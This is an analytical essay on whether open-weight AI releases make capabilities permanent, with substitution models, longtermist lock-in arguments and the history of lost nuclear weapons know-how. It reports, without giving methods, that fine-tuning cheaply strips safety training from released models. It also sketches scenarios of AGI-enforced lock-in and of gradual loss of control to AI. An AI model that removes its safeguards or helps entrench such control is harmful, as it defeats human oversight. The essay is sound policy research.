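# How Permanent Is the Spread of AI Capabilities?

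## The claim that the spread of AI capabilities is permanent

In the study of AI, diffusion is the spread of a capability from its first developer to many other actors. Examples of capabilities include finding flaws in software and talking a beginner through a laboratory procedure. A capability can spread when a rival builds a similar system or a thief copies one, but most of the debate about permanence concerns developers who publish a system for anyone to download. Such a developer cannot take the system back, and many writers infer from this that the spread is permanent and that people fifty years from now will live with the capability whether they want it or not.

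### What a developer publishes

An AI model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Nearly all current models are neural networks, which consist of layers of small processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a strength, stored as a number called a weight. The weights hold what the model has learned, and a file of them and a fairly short program that does the arithmetic are enough to run the model.

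Training sets the weights. The developer feeds the network examples, billions or trillions of them for a large model, and when an output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that later outputs are slightly better. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, that the heaviest stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Running a model, which specialists call inference, uses the weights to compute an output from an input without changing them. Training and inference need very different amounts of compute, meaning computing hardware and running time. Fine-tuning is training a finished model a little further on new examples, for far less than the original training cost.

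Many developers offer closed models, keeping the weights private and letting customers send requests over the internet. Anyone may download, copy, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. People often call such models "open source", usually inaccurately, because most developers withhold the training code and data needed to rebuild them from scratch. The frontier is the set of the most capable models at a given date. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by less than a year on prominent benchmarks.

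### The argument for permanence

Those who call diffusion permanent mostly do so in a sentence or two. Bengio and colleagues state flatly that open-weight releases are irreversible. In *Beyond the Binary*, a report for the Centre for Future Generations, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write that open-weight models "come with no undo button" and that their release creates "permanent and widely distributed access" to advanced capabilities. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a study of who might misuse such models, Zhang (2026) describes an "irreversibility dilemma" that begins when weights become public. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) and the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* both use the word "irreversibly".

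Spelled out, the reasoning runs like this:

1. Anyone who holds the weights can copy them without limit.
2. Nobody can recall the copies.
3. Anyone who holds a copy can remove its safeguards.
4. So a release binds everyone who comes later.

The claim is that the spread of an AI capability takes away later people's option of living in a world where that capability is not freely available.

The premise about copying is easy to support. In 2023 the French company Mistral AI published its model Mixtral 8x7B over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol designed so that no single party controls a transfer. The NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, cites the case in its 2024 report on widely available model weights. Many models are also available through ordinary channels. In July 2025 Özcan and colleagues counted more than 200,000 text-generation models on Hugging Face, the main public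 repository.

Zhang writes that a developer can update a closed model's safety filters, revoke a customer's access, watch for misuse or shut the model down, but can do none of this once a model is published. Bengio and colleagues agree that no "wholesale rollback" is possible, but they add that when a repository takes a model off its site, casual wrongdoers face a significant barrier. Motivated ones can still find a copy that somebody has stored or posted elsewhere.

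The evidence on safeguards is the most concrete. Developers mostly teach a model to refuse dangerous requests by fine-tuning it, and further fine-tuning can undo that training. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) collects several demonstrations: Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's large model Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of compute, and Yang and colleagues did something similar with about a hundred examples. Outside the laboratory, hundreds of versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss with the safeguards removed appeared after its release in August 2025, according to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*. Even *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), which argues that limiting access may undermine safety, grants that users can remove guardrails with minimal computing resources.

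The UK AI Security Institute, with EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, removed harmful material from a model's training data. The resulting model resisted malicious fine-tuning more than ten times as well as models with defences added after training. Fine-tuning can easily remove a model's refusals, but to restore missing knowledge, someone has to supply it. The premise about safeguards therefore holds for most of today's releases, but developers can also leave some capabilities out of a model before they release it.

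### From "cannot recall" to "permanent"

Even if all three premises are true, it does not follow that the spread is permanent, because a developer's inability to recall a release from other people's computers does not determine the state of the world long afterwards. The release will constrain people in the future only if someone keeps a copy, those who want it can find it and have machines to run it, and running it still achieves something.

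Each of these can fail, at least in part. GitHub, the code-hosting company, told the NTIA that anything posted on the internet is obscure by default, and that wide availability depends on platforms and on people sharing it. The NTIA observes that large and heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, which it considers important in judging whether takedown requests can work. The UK AI Security Institute accepts that a release cannot be rolled back, but still recommends halting downloads, which slows the spread, and replacing a harmful model with a safer one so that the harmful one becomes obsolete sooner. None of this undoes the release, but it suggests that permanence is a matter of degree and that what people do afterwards has some influence on it.

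Another difficulty is that a release removes an option only if the option would otherwise have survived. If a rival was going to publish an equally capable model two months later, the first developer brought the date forward by two months, and it is hard to see what else future generations lost. The rival's model is a substitute, meaning another route to the same capability. Theft and independent development can also be substitutes. The usual tool for comparing outcomes with and without a release is marginal risk, the risk that the release adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) applies the same idea in a welfare model of release decisions, where two equally capable AI models can warrant different policies if they differ in the substitutes available, in how far defences reach or in how quickly people deploy them.

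Bengio and colleagues make a good reply to this, which is that every release in a series can look harmless beside the one before it while the series as a whole raises the risk a great deal. On this view, ten developers could each say truthfully that their own model changed little, and each release would pass the test of marginal risk, even though the releases together foreclosed the option. The NTIA, which favours the test, concedes that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another.

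The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a reason for permanence that does not depend on files. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn that cannot be put back: "We can invent but we cannot un-invent." He imagines that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Secrecy fails in this scenario because other physicists work out the method themselves. Even if civilisation collapses as a result, the survivors will pass the knowledge down, or their descendants will rediscover it once they take up physics again.

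The likelihood that others would rediscover a capability is a stronger basis for permanence than the copying of weights, since it would hold even if every copy of the weights were destroyed. But it is in tension with the case against releasing models. The more certain rediscovery is, the less any particular release can have permanently changed. Anyone who blames a release for a lasting loss has to show that the capability remains available once released and that, without the release, it would have been unavailable permanently, or at least for long enough to matter.

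### Four things that spread

Some of the confusion comes from the word "capability", which covers several things that travel together and need not last equally long.

Weights are the simplest case. Copies are exact and do not wear out with use, so the file lasts as long as someone stores it and moves it to new disks when old ones fail.

Some of the know-how to train models is in published papers and code. The rest is tacit knowledge, skill that people pass on by practice without ever fully writing it down. Downloading a model conveys very little of either, and Bengio and colleagues note that the public knows little about how developers make the most advanced systems. If the people who have the tacit skill stop using it and train no successors, it may fade. In the extreme case, which historians of technology call uninvention, a society would have to invent the technology again. Distillation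 is a partial shortcut in which developers train a weaker model to imitate a stronger model's answers, sometimes with as few as 1,000 examples, but it still requires a strong model to imitate.

Model weights can't be used without hardware to run them. Chips break and go out of production, and somebody has to manufacture new ones, which is why proposals for non-proliferation in AI often start from chips.

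Finally, people build habits and institutions on the models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the number of people who now use general-purpose AI in daily life at almost a billion, and GitHub recorded nearly 150,000 open generative-AI projects in 2024, about twice as many as the year before. A company that hands its customer service to one model can switch to another in an afternoon and remain just as dependent on having one. Such habits could outlast any given set of weights by decades, but the argument about copying and recall doesn't apply to them.

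A capability lasts as long as somebody has either the weights and enough compute to run them, or the know-how, data and compute to train a new model. Copies already in circulation would still work if the know-how were lost, and a competent laboratory could train a replacement if every copy disappeared. Compute is the only requirement common to both routes, and running a finished model takes far less of it than training a new one.

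### Availability and consequence

The availability of a capability and its consequence are separate questions. Availability is whether someone who wants the capability can still obtain and run it. Consequence is how much difference it makes to have it, given what others have and how well defended the target is.

A program written in the 1990s to break a cipher then in common use is still on the internet and, with a little patience, runs on a modern laptop. It is probably more available than when it was new, because computers are faster. But banks, browsers and telephone companies have moved to stronger ciphers, so the program can't decrypt anything they send today. It now has little consequence, although a spy who recorded traffic in 1996 and kept the tapes can still use it to read that traffic.

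Nuclear weapons show the reverse. The basic idea has been public for generations, but a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and Bostrom counted only nine states that had one when he wrote. Availability is low, but the consequence remains enormous because nobody has found a reliable defence. Although Bostrom insists that nobody can un-invent anything, he allows that a danger can end. In his terms, a vulnerability "opens" when a dangerous capability appears, and closes when protection becomes affordable or technological regress makes the capability infeasible again. If neither happens, the world becomes permanently vulnerable.

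The distinction is clearest for a fixed capability, meaning a set level of ability such as helping a novice with one given task. A released model falls behind the frontier but does not get worse at the task. Whether the task still achieves anything depends on how people have adapted in the meantime, for example during what Helen Toner calls the adaptation buffer, the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability.

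### The positions, and what could decide between them

Some writers hold that diffusion is permanent and rules out later correction. Özcan and colleagues take roughly this view, as does Zhang, and both conclude that developers must get their checks right before release because they will have no chance afterwards. Others can accept that every copy survives and still expect the copies to stop mattering as newer models outclass them and defenders catch up. The UK AI Security Institute's remark about speeding a model's obsolescence lends this view some support, although the Institute itself treats open release as a serious risk. Diffusion may also be reversible in principle, because skills die out or hardware becomes scarce. These views conflict less than they seem to, because an old tool for attacking software and an old guide to growing a pathogen could easily have different futures.

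Nobody can observe permanence. GPT-2, whose weights OpenAI released in 2019, is only seven years old, so any claim about later generations rests on inference. Formal models can show which assumptions make a release matter in the long run, but someone has to supply the numbers. The history of lost and abandoned technologies covers centuries, though most of them were much harder to copy than model weights. Measurements of how quickly workers and organisations forget a skill help estimate how long know-how lasts, and data on chips help estimate who will be able to run old models.

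Download counts and repository records show whether people still want the released models. Security tests set models against defended software, and uplift studies in biology compare people who have an AI model with people who have, say, only the internet. Zhang cites David Krueger, a machine-learning professor at Mila, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Similarly, finding one working copy proves that a model is still available, but failing to find one is weak evidence that it is gone. The NTIA also observed that researchers mostly study models that are already out, so evidence that would have justified withholding a model may emerge only after its release.

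## Theory: when an irreversible release makes a lasting difference

A file of weights can survive for centuries and still change very little if an equivalent file would have appeared a few weeks later. Longtermists such as the philosopher William MacAskill, who think improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, have to tell changes that last from changes that merely come early. *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) factors the value of a state of affairs into its significance (the average value per unit of time) and its persistence (how long it lasts). It adds a third factor, contingency, to capture how much of that value is due to a particular decision, defined as the share of the state's duration that can be attributed to that decision.

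Suppose the rival was two months from publishing an equally capable model, and people go on using such models for fifty years. The persistence is fifty years, but only two months of that are due to the first developer, so the contingency is about 0.3%. If nobody else would ever have built such a model, the contingency is 100%. The same file is released in both cases and nobody can recall it in either, so the impossibility of recall is evidence of persistence but not of contingency, and foreclosure requires both.

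### What a release adds to each actor

Daniel Commey's *Who Does Withholding Delay?* gives a way to calculate how quickly a release stops making a difference. The calculation starts with a laboratory that has already trained a model useful for both attack and defence. The laboratory can keep the model on its own servers and control who uses it, give selected defenders a head start and publish later, publish at once with safeguards, or publish at once with hardly any. The choice affects three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as a state agency or an organised criminal group, will make some effort to get the capability. Casual misusers will use it if it is easy to get. Defenders are scattered across many organisations, often with little money.

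If the laboratory withholds the model, the adversaries and the defenders look for substitutes. They might develop their own model, steal one, distil one from a hosted service, buy access through an intermediary or wait for a competitor to publish. Commey treats the wait as random, with a constant chance of success per unit of time, given by a rate of λ (lambda) per year. The average wait is 1/λ years, and the chance that an actor still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). If several independent routes are open, their rates add up, so every extra route shortens the average wait.

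A release gives everybody the model immediately. If an actor would have found a substitute by time t anyway, the release leaves them no better off at that point. An actor who would still be waiting gains the model's full usefulness, q. The probability of still waiting at time t is e^(−λt), so the release adds q·e^(−λt) to an actor's expected capability at that time.

In his baseline, Commey sets λ at 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders. Casual misusers have hardly any access to substitutes, so their rate is close to zero. The share of the added capability that remains is then:

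| Actor | λ per year | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 39% | 6% | under 0.01% |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 50% | 12% | about 0.1% |
| Casual misusers | near 0 | nearly all | nearly all | nearly all |

Over those ten years, the gap between what the adversaries have and what they would have had anyway shrinks, even though the adversaries do not get any weaker. Summed over all future years, the gain is q times the average wait. On these numbers, a release that can never be undone is equivalent to giving adversaries such as a hostile intelligence service the model about 1.05 years early, and defenders about 1.43 years early.

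Nobody has measured these rates, though. Commey calls them illustrative assumptions and lists the time sophisticated actors need to find a substitute as one of six unknown quantities that his model requires. Changing the rate changes the result greatly. At a rate of 0.2 a year, 55% of the added capability would remain after three years, but at 2 a year, only about a quarter of 1% would. The rates can also change which group gains more. If a release is equally useful to both groups, it adds more to the one that finds substitutes more slowly. In the baseline that is the defenders, but Commey also works through a case in which defenders have a rate of 1.5 and adversaries 0.2. In that case, the release adds 3.7 times as much to the adversaries as to the defenders after a year.

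The bottom row of the table is the model's best support for calling diffusion permanent. A casual misuser won't steal weights or train a model, so his rate stays near zero as long as no other developer publishes one. That is a lot to assume when open-weight models trail closed ones by months. If one laboratory is deciding alone and its rivals are about to publish, its release gives even the casual misuser the capability only a few months sooner.

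A law that stopped all developers from releasing at once would make the difference between release and restraint last much longer, because it would close several of the routes to a substitute and lower every group's λ. Commey rules out such a common shock by assuming that each group's rate stays constant and that the groups find substitutes independently. Bengio and colleagues make the same point when they criticize marginal risk, since each release can have a low contingency even when the practice of releasing has a high one.

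### The price of not being able to take it back

Besides counting yearly benefits and harms, Commey accounts for irreversibility by subtracting a one-time penalty from any policy that publishes weights. The penalty covers losses from the model's persistence, or from the inability to recall it, that the yearly terms miss. He also assumes the size of this penalty, which in his normalised units is 0.38 for a release with safeguards, 0.52 for one without, and zero for controlled access.

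The one-time cost matters more than its size suggests, because Commey discounts the future steeply. At his baseline discount rate of 0.35 a year, harm ten years from now counts for 3% of the same harm today, and harm twenty years from now for less than 0.1%. Harm to later generations therefore adds almost nothing to the yearly terms. If a release does them lasting damage, nearly all of that damage has to be included in the one-time cost, so the model can't be used to estimate how large it is.

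The cost also affects which policy is best. In the baseline, the best policy gives selected defenders a head start of 1.72 years before publication, and it beats immediate release with safeguards by 0.045 units. Postponing publication by 1.72 years reduces the discounted one-time cost from 0.38 to about 0.21. This reduction of 0.17 is nearly four times the 0.045 margin, so without the cost, a head start of that length would be worse than immediate release. If the cost were about 0.73, immediate release would be worse than even permanent controlled access. Commey says that his rankings depend on the ranges he chose. Across thousands of combinations of inputs, controlled access is best in 8% of cases with narrow ranges and 32% with wide ones.

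Economists can calculate part of the loss from making an irreversible decision early, instead of assuming it. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied irreversible decisions, such as developing a wilderness, where waiting would bring better information. The OECD defines their concept, quasi-option value, as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

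Suppose a model is equally likely to be harmless, bringing society 10 units of benefit a year, or harmful, doing 8 units of harm a year, and that a year of study will show which it is. Publishing now yields an average net benefit of 1 a year, or 2 over two years. Waiting yields nothing in the first year, but the developer then publishes only if the model is harmless, for an average benefit of 5. Publishing now is therefore worse by 3. If the second period lasts ten years instead of one, publishing now yields 11 and waiting yields 50, a difference of 39. But if a rival will publish an equivalent model after the first year whatever the study finds, waiting yields only 1, and publishing now is better. The release is irreversible in all three cases, but the size of the loss depends on how long a harmful model could otherwise have been kept unavailable.

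### Why substitutes keep arriving

Even if nobody stole or published weights, substitutes would arrive once training became cheap enough for more people to build their own models. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) treats a model's performance as a function of the developer's spending on training compute. Performance at a given level of spending rises over time because better chips provide more computation per dollar and better algorithms get more performance out of each computation.

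The rise has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more people can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance each year, so those who could already afford a good model can train a better one.

Pilz and colleagues consider three developers with fixed budgets: a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual. At first, none of them can train a model with what the paper calls Capability X. The investor can after one round of improvements, the company after two and the individual after three, by which time the other two have moved well beyond Capability X. If the investor publishes its weights as soon as it reaches Capability X, the individual gets the capability two rounds early. Pilz and colleagues call such a release "irreversible proliferation", but their model implies that the capability would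 have spread without it.

The access effect therefore makes a capability more persistent and its spread less dependent on any one release, much as rediscovery does in Bostrom's argument. The effect is not certain, because chips and algorithms must continue to improve and people must be able to buy the chips. Some capabilities also need relatively little compute to begin with. Pilz and colleagues point out that AlphaFold, a program for predicting the structure of proteins, needed about a thousandth of the training compute of GPT-3, a language model of the same year. Small groups might be able to develop a dangerous tool of that kind almost from the start.

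The performance effect is the main theoretical reason to expect a released model to matter less as it ages. If large developers stay ahead, they can use their better models to find flaws in software before anyone with an older model exploits them. They have also raised their spending faster than others, which widens their lead.

This protection can disappear once performance reaches a ceiling. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget adds almost nothing, and everyone else catches up. A leader at the ceiling can still run more copies of its model than an attacker can, but whether that helps depends on whether the capability favours attack or defence. Pilz and colleagues worry most about biotechnology, where an attacker could use a weaker protein predictor to design a toxic agent that defenders may not be able to cure even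 with a very capable one.

### Fixed capabilities and the time to adapt

The AI policy researcher Helen Toner builds a policy argument on the same trend in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She is responding to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who want to keep dangerous models away from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, guarding weights and building in safeguards. Toner distinguishes between policies that target frontier systems and policies that target a fixed capability, such as helping a novice to hack the US power grid. Frontier systems keep getting more expensive to train, so a government can watch the few companies able to afford them. The cost of reaching a fixed capability, however, falls quickly after somebody first does so.

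Toner argues that controls on a fixed AI capability would become more invasive and less effective each year, because the capability would need less computing power over time. She says a capability that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. As an analogy, she imagines a nuclear bomb that needed less uranium every year. Inspectors could begin by watching enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

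Toner therefore recommends making the most of the adaptation buffer, the period when society already knows what attackers will soon be able to do. Governments could use it to help power and water companies rework their security, to screen orders for synthetic DNA, or to stockpile protective equipment. Developers can lengthen the buffer by holding back new capabilities for a while, which she supports, and researchers can lengthen it by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier, so that preparation starts sooner.

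In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) describe what this preparation could involve. They define adaptation as reducing the harm from an existing capability at a given level of spread. In the terms used here, adaptation lowers consequence without changing availability. In their example, a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails that trick a company's staff into giving away passwords. The company can make its employees' contact details harder to find, which makes the attack harder to attempt. It can train staff and limit who may open sensitive files, so that fewer attempts succeed. It can also plant false documents on its servers, so that a successful thief learns less. Bernardi and colleagues caution that adaptation usually takes deliberate effort. For example, British pedestrian deaths fell partly because of speed limits and safety campaigns,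 not only because people became more careful.

A long buffer is useful only if defenders act faster than attackers find other routes. Commey derives the chance that a typical defender with early access puts protection in place both before publication and before a sophisticated adversary finds a substitute. In his baseline, where the defender takes about five months on average and the head start is 1.72 years, the chance is 72%. If the defender takes two years on average and the adversary three months, the chance is about 11%, whether the head start is one year or unlimited. Hospitals and small water companies may well be closer to the second case. If so, delaying publication longer would do little to protect them against a determined state.

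Toner does not promise that buffers will be long enough. If AI advances so fast that several threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval, she does not "particularly like our chances". Critical infrastructure may also prove very hard to secure, or somebody might discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Old models therefore might not fade in importance. Their weights do not change after release, but people can find better ways to use them, so a model could become more consequential years after defenders thought they had dealt with it. Toner also excludes AI takeover from her argument. People have long experience of adapting to powerful tools in bad hands, she writes, but none with machines more capable than themselves.

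### Brief capabilities with permanent effects

The reasons to expect a capability's importance to fade, such as substitutes and better defences, all concern how long it makes a difference to what people can do. Those who call diffusion permanent can accept all these reasons and still argue that the effects of what people do with a capability may last much longer than its importance.

Catastrophe is the simplest case. Suppose defenders need three years to neutralise a capability, and until then an adversary with that capability has a 2% chance each year of causing an unrecoverable disaster. If the adversary's substitution rate is 0.95, a release adds almost exactly one year of exposure during those three years, which raises the risk by about two percentage points. For a casual misuser with the same 2% yearly chance and no substitute, it adds all three years and nearly six points. By the fourth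 year the release no longer affects anyone's ability to attack, but a disaster in the second year would still be permanent. Most misuse, such as fraud or data theft, does damage that people usually recover from, so the argument applies only to capabilities that could plausibly cause irreversible harm.

A temporary advantage could also become lasting power. MacAskill discusses this in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI. He answers the objection that the effects of present actions "wash out" over long periods, as nearly all effects of past actions seem to have done. An effect escapes this objection only if it could easily have gone otherwise, lasts for a good part of civilisation's future and changes that future's expected value.

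He relies on *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, which defines a feature of society as locked in once much of the earlier uncertainty about its long-run form has gone. The paper describes how a dominant power could make a constitution last indefinitely by using artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work that people can. The rulers would train an AGI to enforce the constitution, put it in charge of the police and the army, and store copies of its weights in many places. They would periodically reload the original to check that later versions had not drifted from their purpose. Human institutions change partly because officials die and their successors want different things. An institution that runs on exact copies need not change for that reason, so the durability of weights, which makes a release hard to undo,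 could also make a government hard to remove.

The rulers would not need this technology on the first day. MacAskill imagines a world government that can secure its position for ten years, uses that time to secure another twenty, and then uses those twenty to secure forty more. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". A head start of about a year, such as the adversaries get in Commey's baseline, could be enough if its holders used it to secure the next ten years.

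It is less clear that this is a reason not to release models. MacAskill mostly fears that a few people will gain power over everyone else, and withholding a powerful model leaves it with a few people. Bernardi and colleagues list distributing decision-making power as a benefit of open weights. However, MacAskill also expects that widely accessible bioweapons would give governments a reason for mass surveillance, which would help those in power stay there. A release could therefore contribute indirectly to permanent rule through the emergency measures it provoked, long after the model was out of date.

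All of this is conjecture about institutions that don't exist yet. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky lists lock-in among the weakest parts of his case that this could be the most important century in history, and calls his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". MacAskill says he is not confident that the events he describes will happen, only that they are likely enough to matter. Even so, the possibility of lock-in exposes a gap in the arguments that advantages fade, because a formula for an advantage's decline leaves out what its holder builds in the meantime.

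Dependence on AI is a more ordinary way for a brief advantage to have long effects. Pilz and colleagues observe that a company with a temporary lead can build its model into products people already use, as Google did with its chatbot in search and office software. Switching then takes customers time and money, so they may stay after rivals have caught up. One of Bernardi and colleagues' three example threats is a gradual loss of control to AI decision-makers, which starts with people relying on such systems more and more. They make no claim about how likely this is.

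A benefits office might adopt a model to assess claims, rewrite its procedures around it, stop training assessors and let the experienced ones retire. The model might be better than its rivals for only a year or so. Ten years later it would be obsolete and the office would have replaced it twice, but the office still couldn't go back to human assessment without hiring and training a new department.

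The contingency test applies here as well. If the office would have bought a similar system the following year, it would have become dependent anyway, and the release changed only the date and perhaps the supplier. The release caused the dependence only if starting early changed where the office ended up. For example, the office might have laid off its assessors before anyone had found out how often the model was wrong, while an office that adopted a year later would have known to keep them.

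## History: whether technologies have been lost or given up

When the last experienced assessor retires from a benefits office, the rule book remains but much of the skill of applying it is lost. We can look to history to see whether a whole technology can disappear in the same way. The nuclear bomb is a demanding test because Bostrom and many others treat it as the standard example of an invention that nobody can take back.

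### Skill that nobody wrote down

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that people could lose the ability to make nuclear weapons. If design stops and no new generation learns the work, they wrote, the weapons will have been uninvented "in an important (though qualified) sense".

The argument depends on the difference between explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols and store, and tacit knowledge, which they can't. Explicit knowledge that many people have stored will survive anything short of a social catastrophe. But if no one has the tacit skill anymore, later engineers might have every drawing and still have to repeat the original trial and error.

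The founders of Los Alamos, the wartime laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, expected to need little beyond the physics they already had. In May 1942 its future director, Robert Oppenheimer, thought that about six physicists could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory was for 38 scientists and assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000, and most of the unexpected work was practical engineering.

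MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories, most of them American. By then designers relied on simulation programs of up to a million lines, but they said that the programs only approximated reality and that their predictions often differed from the results of test explosions. Designers needed judgement to know which results to trust, and they learned it by working beside senior colleagues. A newcomer took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One interviewee estimated that the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s. Another had tried and failed to write down everything he knew in a classified textbook. Factory workers also used their experience to fill gaps in the specifications.

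These people had a reason to stress their own judgement. Governments were discussing a ban on nuclear tests, and a laboratory that depends on experienced designers has a good argument for letting them keep testing. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge this, but reply that the few laboratory staff who favoured a ban also thought judgement essential, as did the computing specialists, who might have gained by claiming that their programs were enough.

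### How much work a design saves

If drawings and data were enough, a state that obtained them should have been able to build a bomb much faster than the Americans had. MacKenzie and Spinardi collected the dates:

| State | Start | First test | Years | What it started with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | Published physics |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | A spy's diagram and description of the American bomb |
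| United Kingdom | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Over twenty scientists who had worked at Los Alamos |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No known attempt to copy a design |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | about 9 | Soviet training and equipment, but no full design |
| India | about 1964 | 1974 | about 10 | Little reliable information |

Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the American bomb, passed its description to Soviet intelligence, and the Soviet team decided to copy it. Yuli Khariton, who led the team, asked for seventy people for the first design centre, and officials asked why he needed so many. In the end he needed many times that number. He later said that his staff still had to do all the same calculations and experiments as the Americans.

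Some of that repetition may have had little to do with tacit knowledge. Only Khariton and a few trusted colleagues saw the documents from Fuchs, so much of the staff could not have used them. Khariton also had an interest in giving his own scientists the credit. The British scientists, too, repeated some experiments simply because they had left their written records in America. Even so, they had planned in 1944 for an atomic research establishment with fewer than 400 staff, but by the start of 1952 the programme had over 5,000, including more than 1,000 working on the weapon itself. They were still solving practical problems in the last months before the test.

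Later programmes fit the same pattern. American officials said that China had given Pakistan the detailed design of a bomb China had already tested, but that Pakistani engineers still needed several years to master part of it. Iraq began its programme in the mid-1970s, bought much of the specialised equipment abroad and obtained relevant computer programs, but had no bomb by 1991. An Israeli air raid in 1981 and the difficulty of enriching uranium explain part of the delay. International inspectors who examined the programme after the Gulf War also found a shortage of skilled people.

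The record of first nuclear tests is evidence against the idea that the work depends heavily on skills newcomers lack. Every programme on record except Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, seems to have succeeded at its first attempt. Livermore had access to all of Los Alamos's documents, and its first two tests, in 1953, failed so badly that one left the tower that had held the device still standing. But Livermore had deliberately tried something different from what Los Alamos had done, so its failures are weak evidence about how hard it is to copy an existing design.

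The dates also combine the time spent designing a weapon with the time spent producing its nuclear material. Every state in the table had to produce its own uranium or plutonium, which took far more money and labour than design. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Michael Aaron Dennis writes that a new nuclear state needs, among other things, nuclear material, processing plants, money and institutions able to run a large construction project. A country that lacks these will be slow to build a bomb however skilled its designers are. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that nobody can tell from the historical record how much time design needs, and claim only that the evidence as a whole indicates that tacit knowledge is important.

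They qualify their conclusion in several other ways. A later state could learn some of the skills from the civilian nuclear industry or from conventional weapons work. Machines now do some of what early teams did by hand. A crude weapon might need much less judgement than the sophisticated ones their interviewees designed. They expect that after a long break, perhaps two generations, even a state with detailed records would need considerable effort to rebuild an arsenal, and that inspectors might notice before it finished. They compare the need for tacit knowledge to friction, which slows movement but does not prevent it.

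### The Nth Country Experiment

In the 1960s, the Livermore laboratory tested how far explicit knowledge could take a newcomer. It called the secret project the Nth Country Experiment, after whichever country would be next to build a nuclear bomb. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes how the laboratory chose three young physicists with recent doctorates because they knew nothing about weapons. Using only unclassified sources, they had to produce a credible design that would give a small nation real influence abroad.

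The experiment began in May 1964 with two physicists, and a third joined when one of them left. They had a library and some computing time. When they needed a test they could not run, they described it in writing, and weapons experts at the laboratory sent back the result it would have produced. They rejected the easier of the two known approaches as too simple to prove anything. By the time the experiment ended in April 1967, they had spent about three person-years on the work, and the laboratory's experts judged the design credible.

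This is a problem for the idea of uninvention. If three inexperienced physicists could do the design work from a library in the 1960s, people could still produce a basic design even if every experienced designer disappeared. The three also knew from the start that such weapons worked, as any future designer will.

But nobody built the weapon. The physicists never had to obtain or machine the material, or find out why a part that was correct on paper kept failing in the workshop, work that had occupied most of the staff at Los Alamos and in the Soviet Union. People with twenty years of experience and a large store of test data also answered their written questions. A country working alone would have had to do each experiment itself, and would sometimes have done it badly. The result fits MacKenzie and Spinardi's evidence if tacit knowledge matters less for designing a simple weapon than for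 making one, or for keeping a complicated one in working order.

### Fogbank

The United States has lost part of its ability to make a warhead. The W76, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles, contains a classified material code-named Fogbank. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American warheads, was preparing to refurbish the W76 and needed more Fogbank. According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), an audit for Congress, the agency recognised that it no longer had the knowledge, expertise or facilities to make it. The auditors, quoted in Fox News' *Nuclear Warhead Upgrade Delayed Government Labs Forgot How to Make Parts*, explained that the agency had kept few records of how it made the material in the 1980s, and that almost all the staff who understood production had retired or left.

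NNSA planned to build a new factory early, practise in an existing pilot plant during construction, and consider a substitute for Fogbank. The factory opened about a year late, the agency did not use the pilot plant as planned, and only late in the project did it develop a substitute that was cheaper and easier to make. The first refurbished W76, due in September 2007, was ready in September 2008, and NNSA spent $69 million on the problems with Fogbank.

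Los Alamos's *Nuclear Weapons Journal* later gave part of the technical explanation. Modern purification removed an essential impurity from the raw material. The workers of the 1980s had not known that the impurity mattered, so they could not have written down its role or taught it to an apprentice. It was in the product only because of how their suppliers and plant happened to work. A more complete archive might therefore not have prevented the loss.

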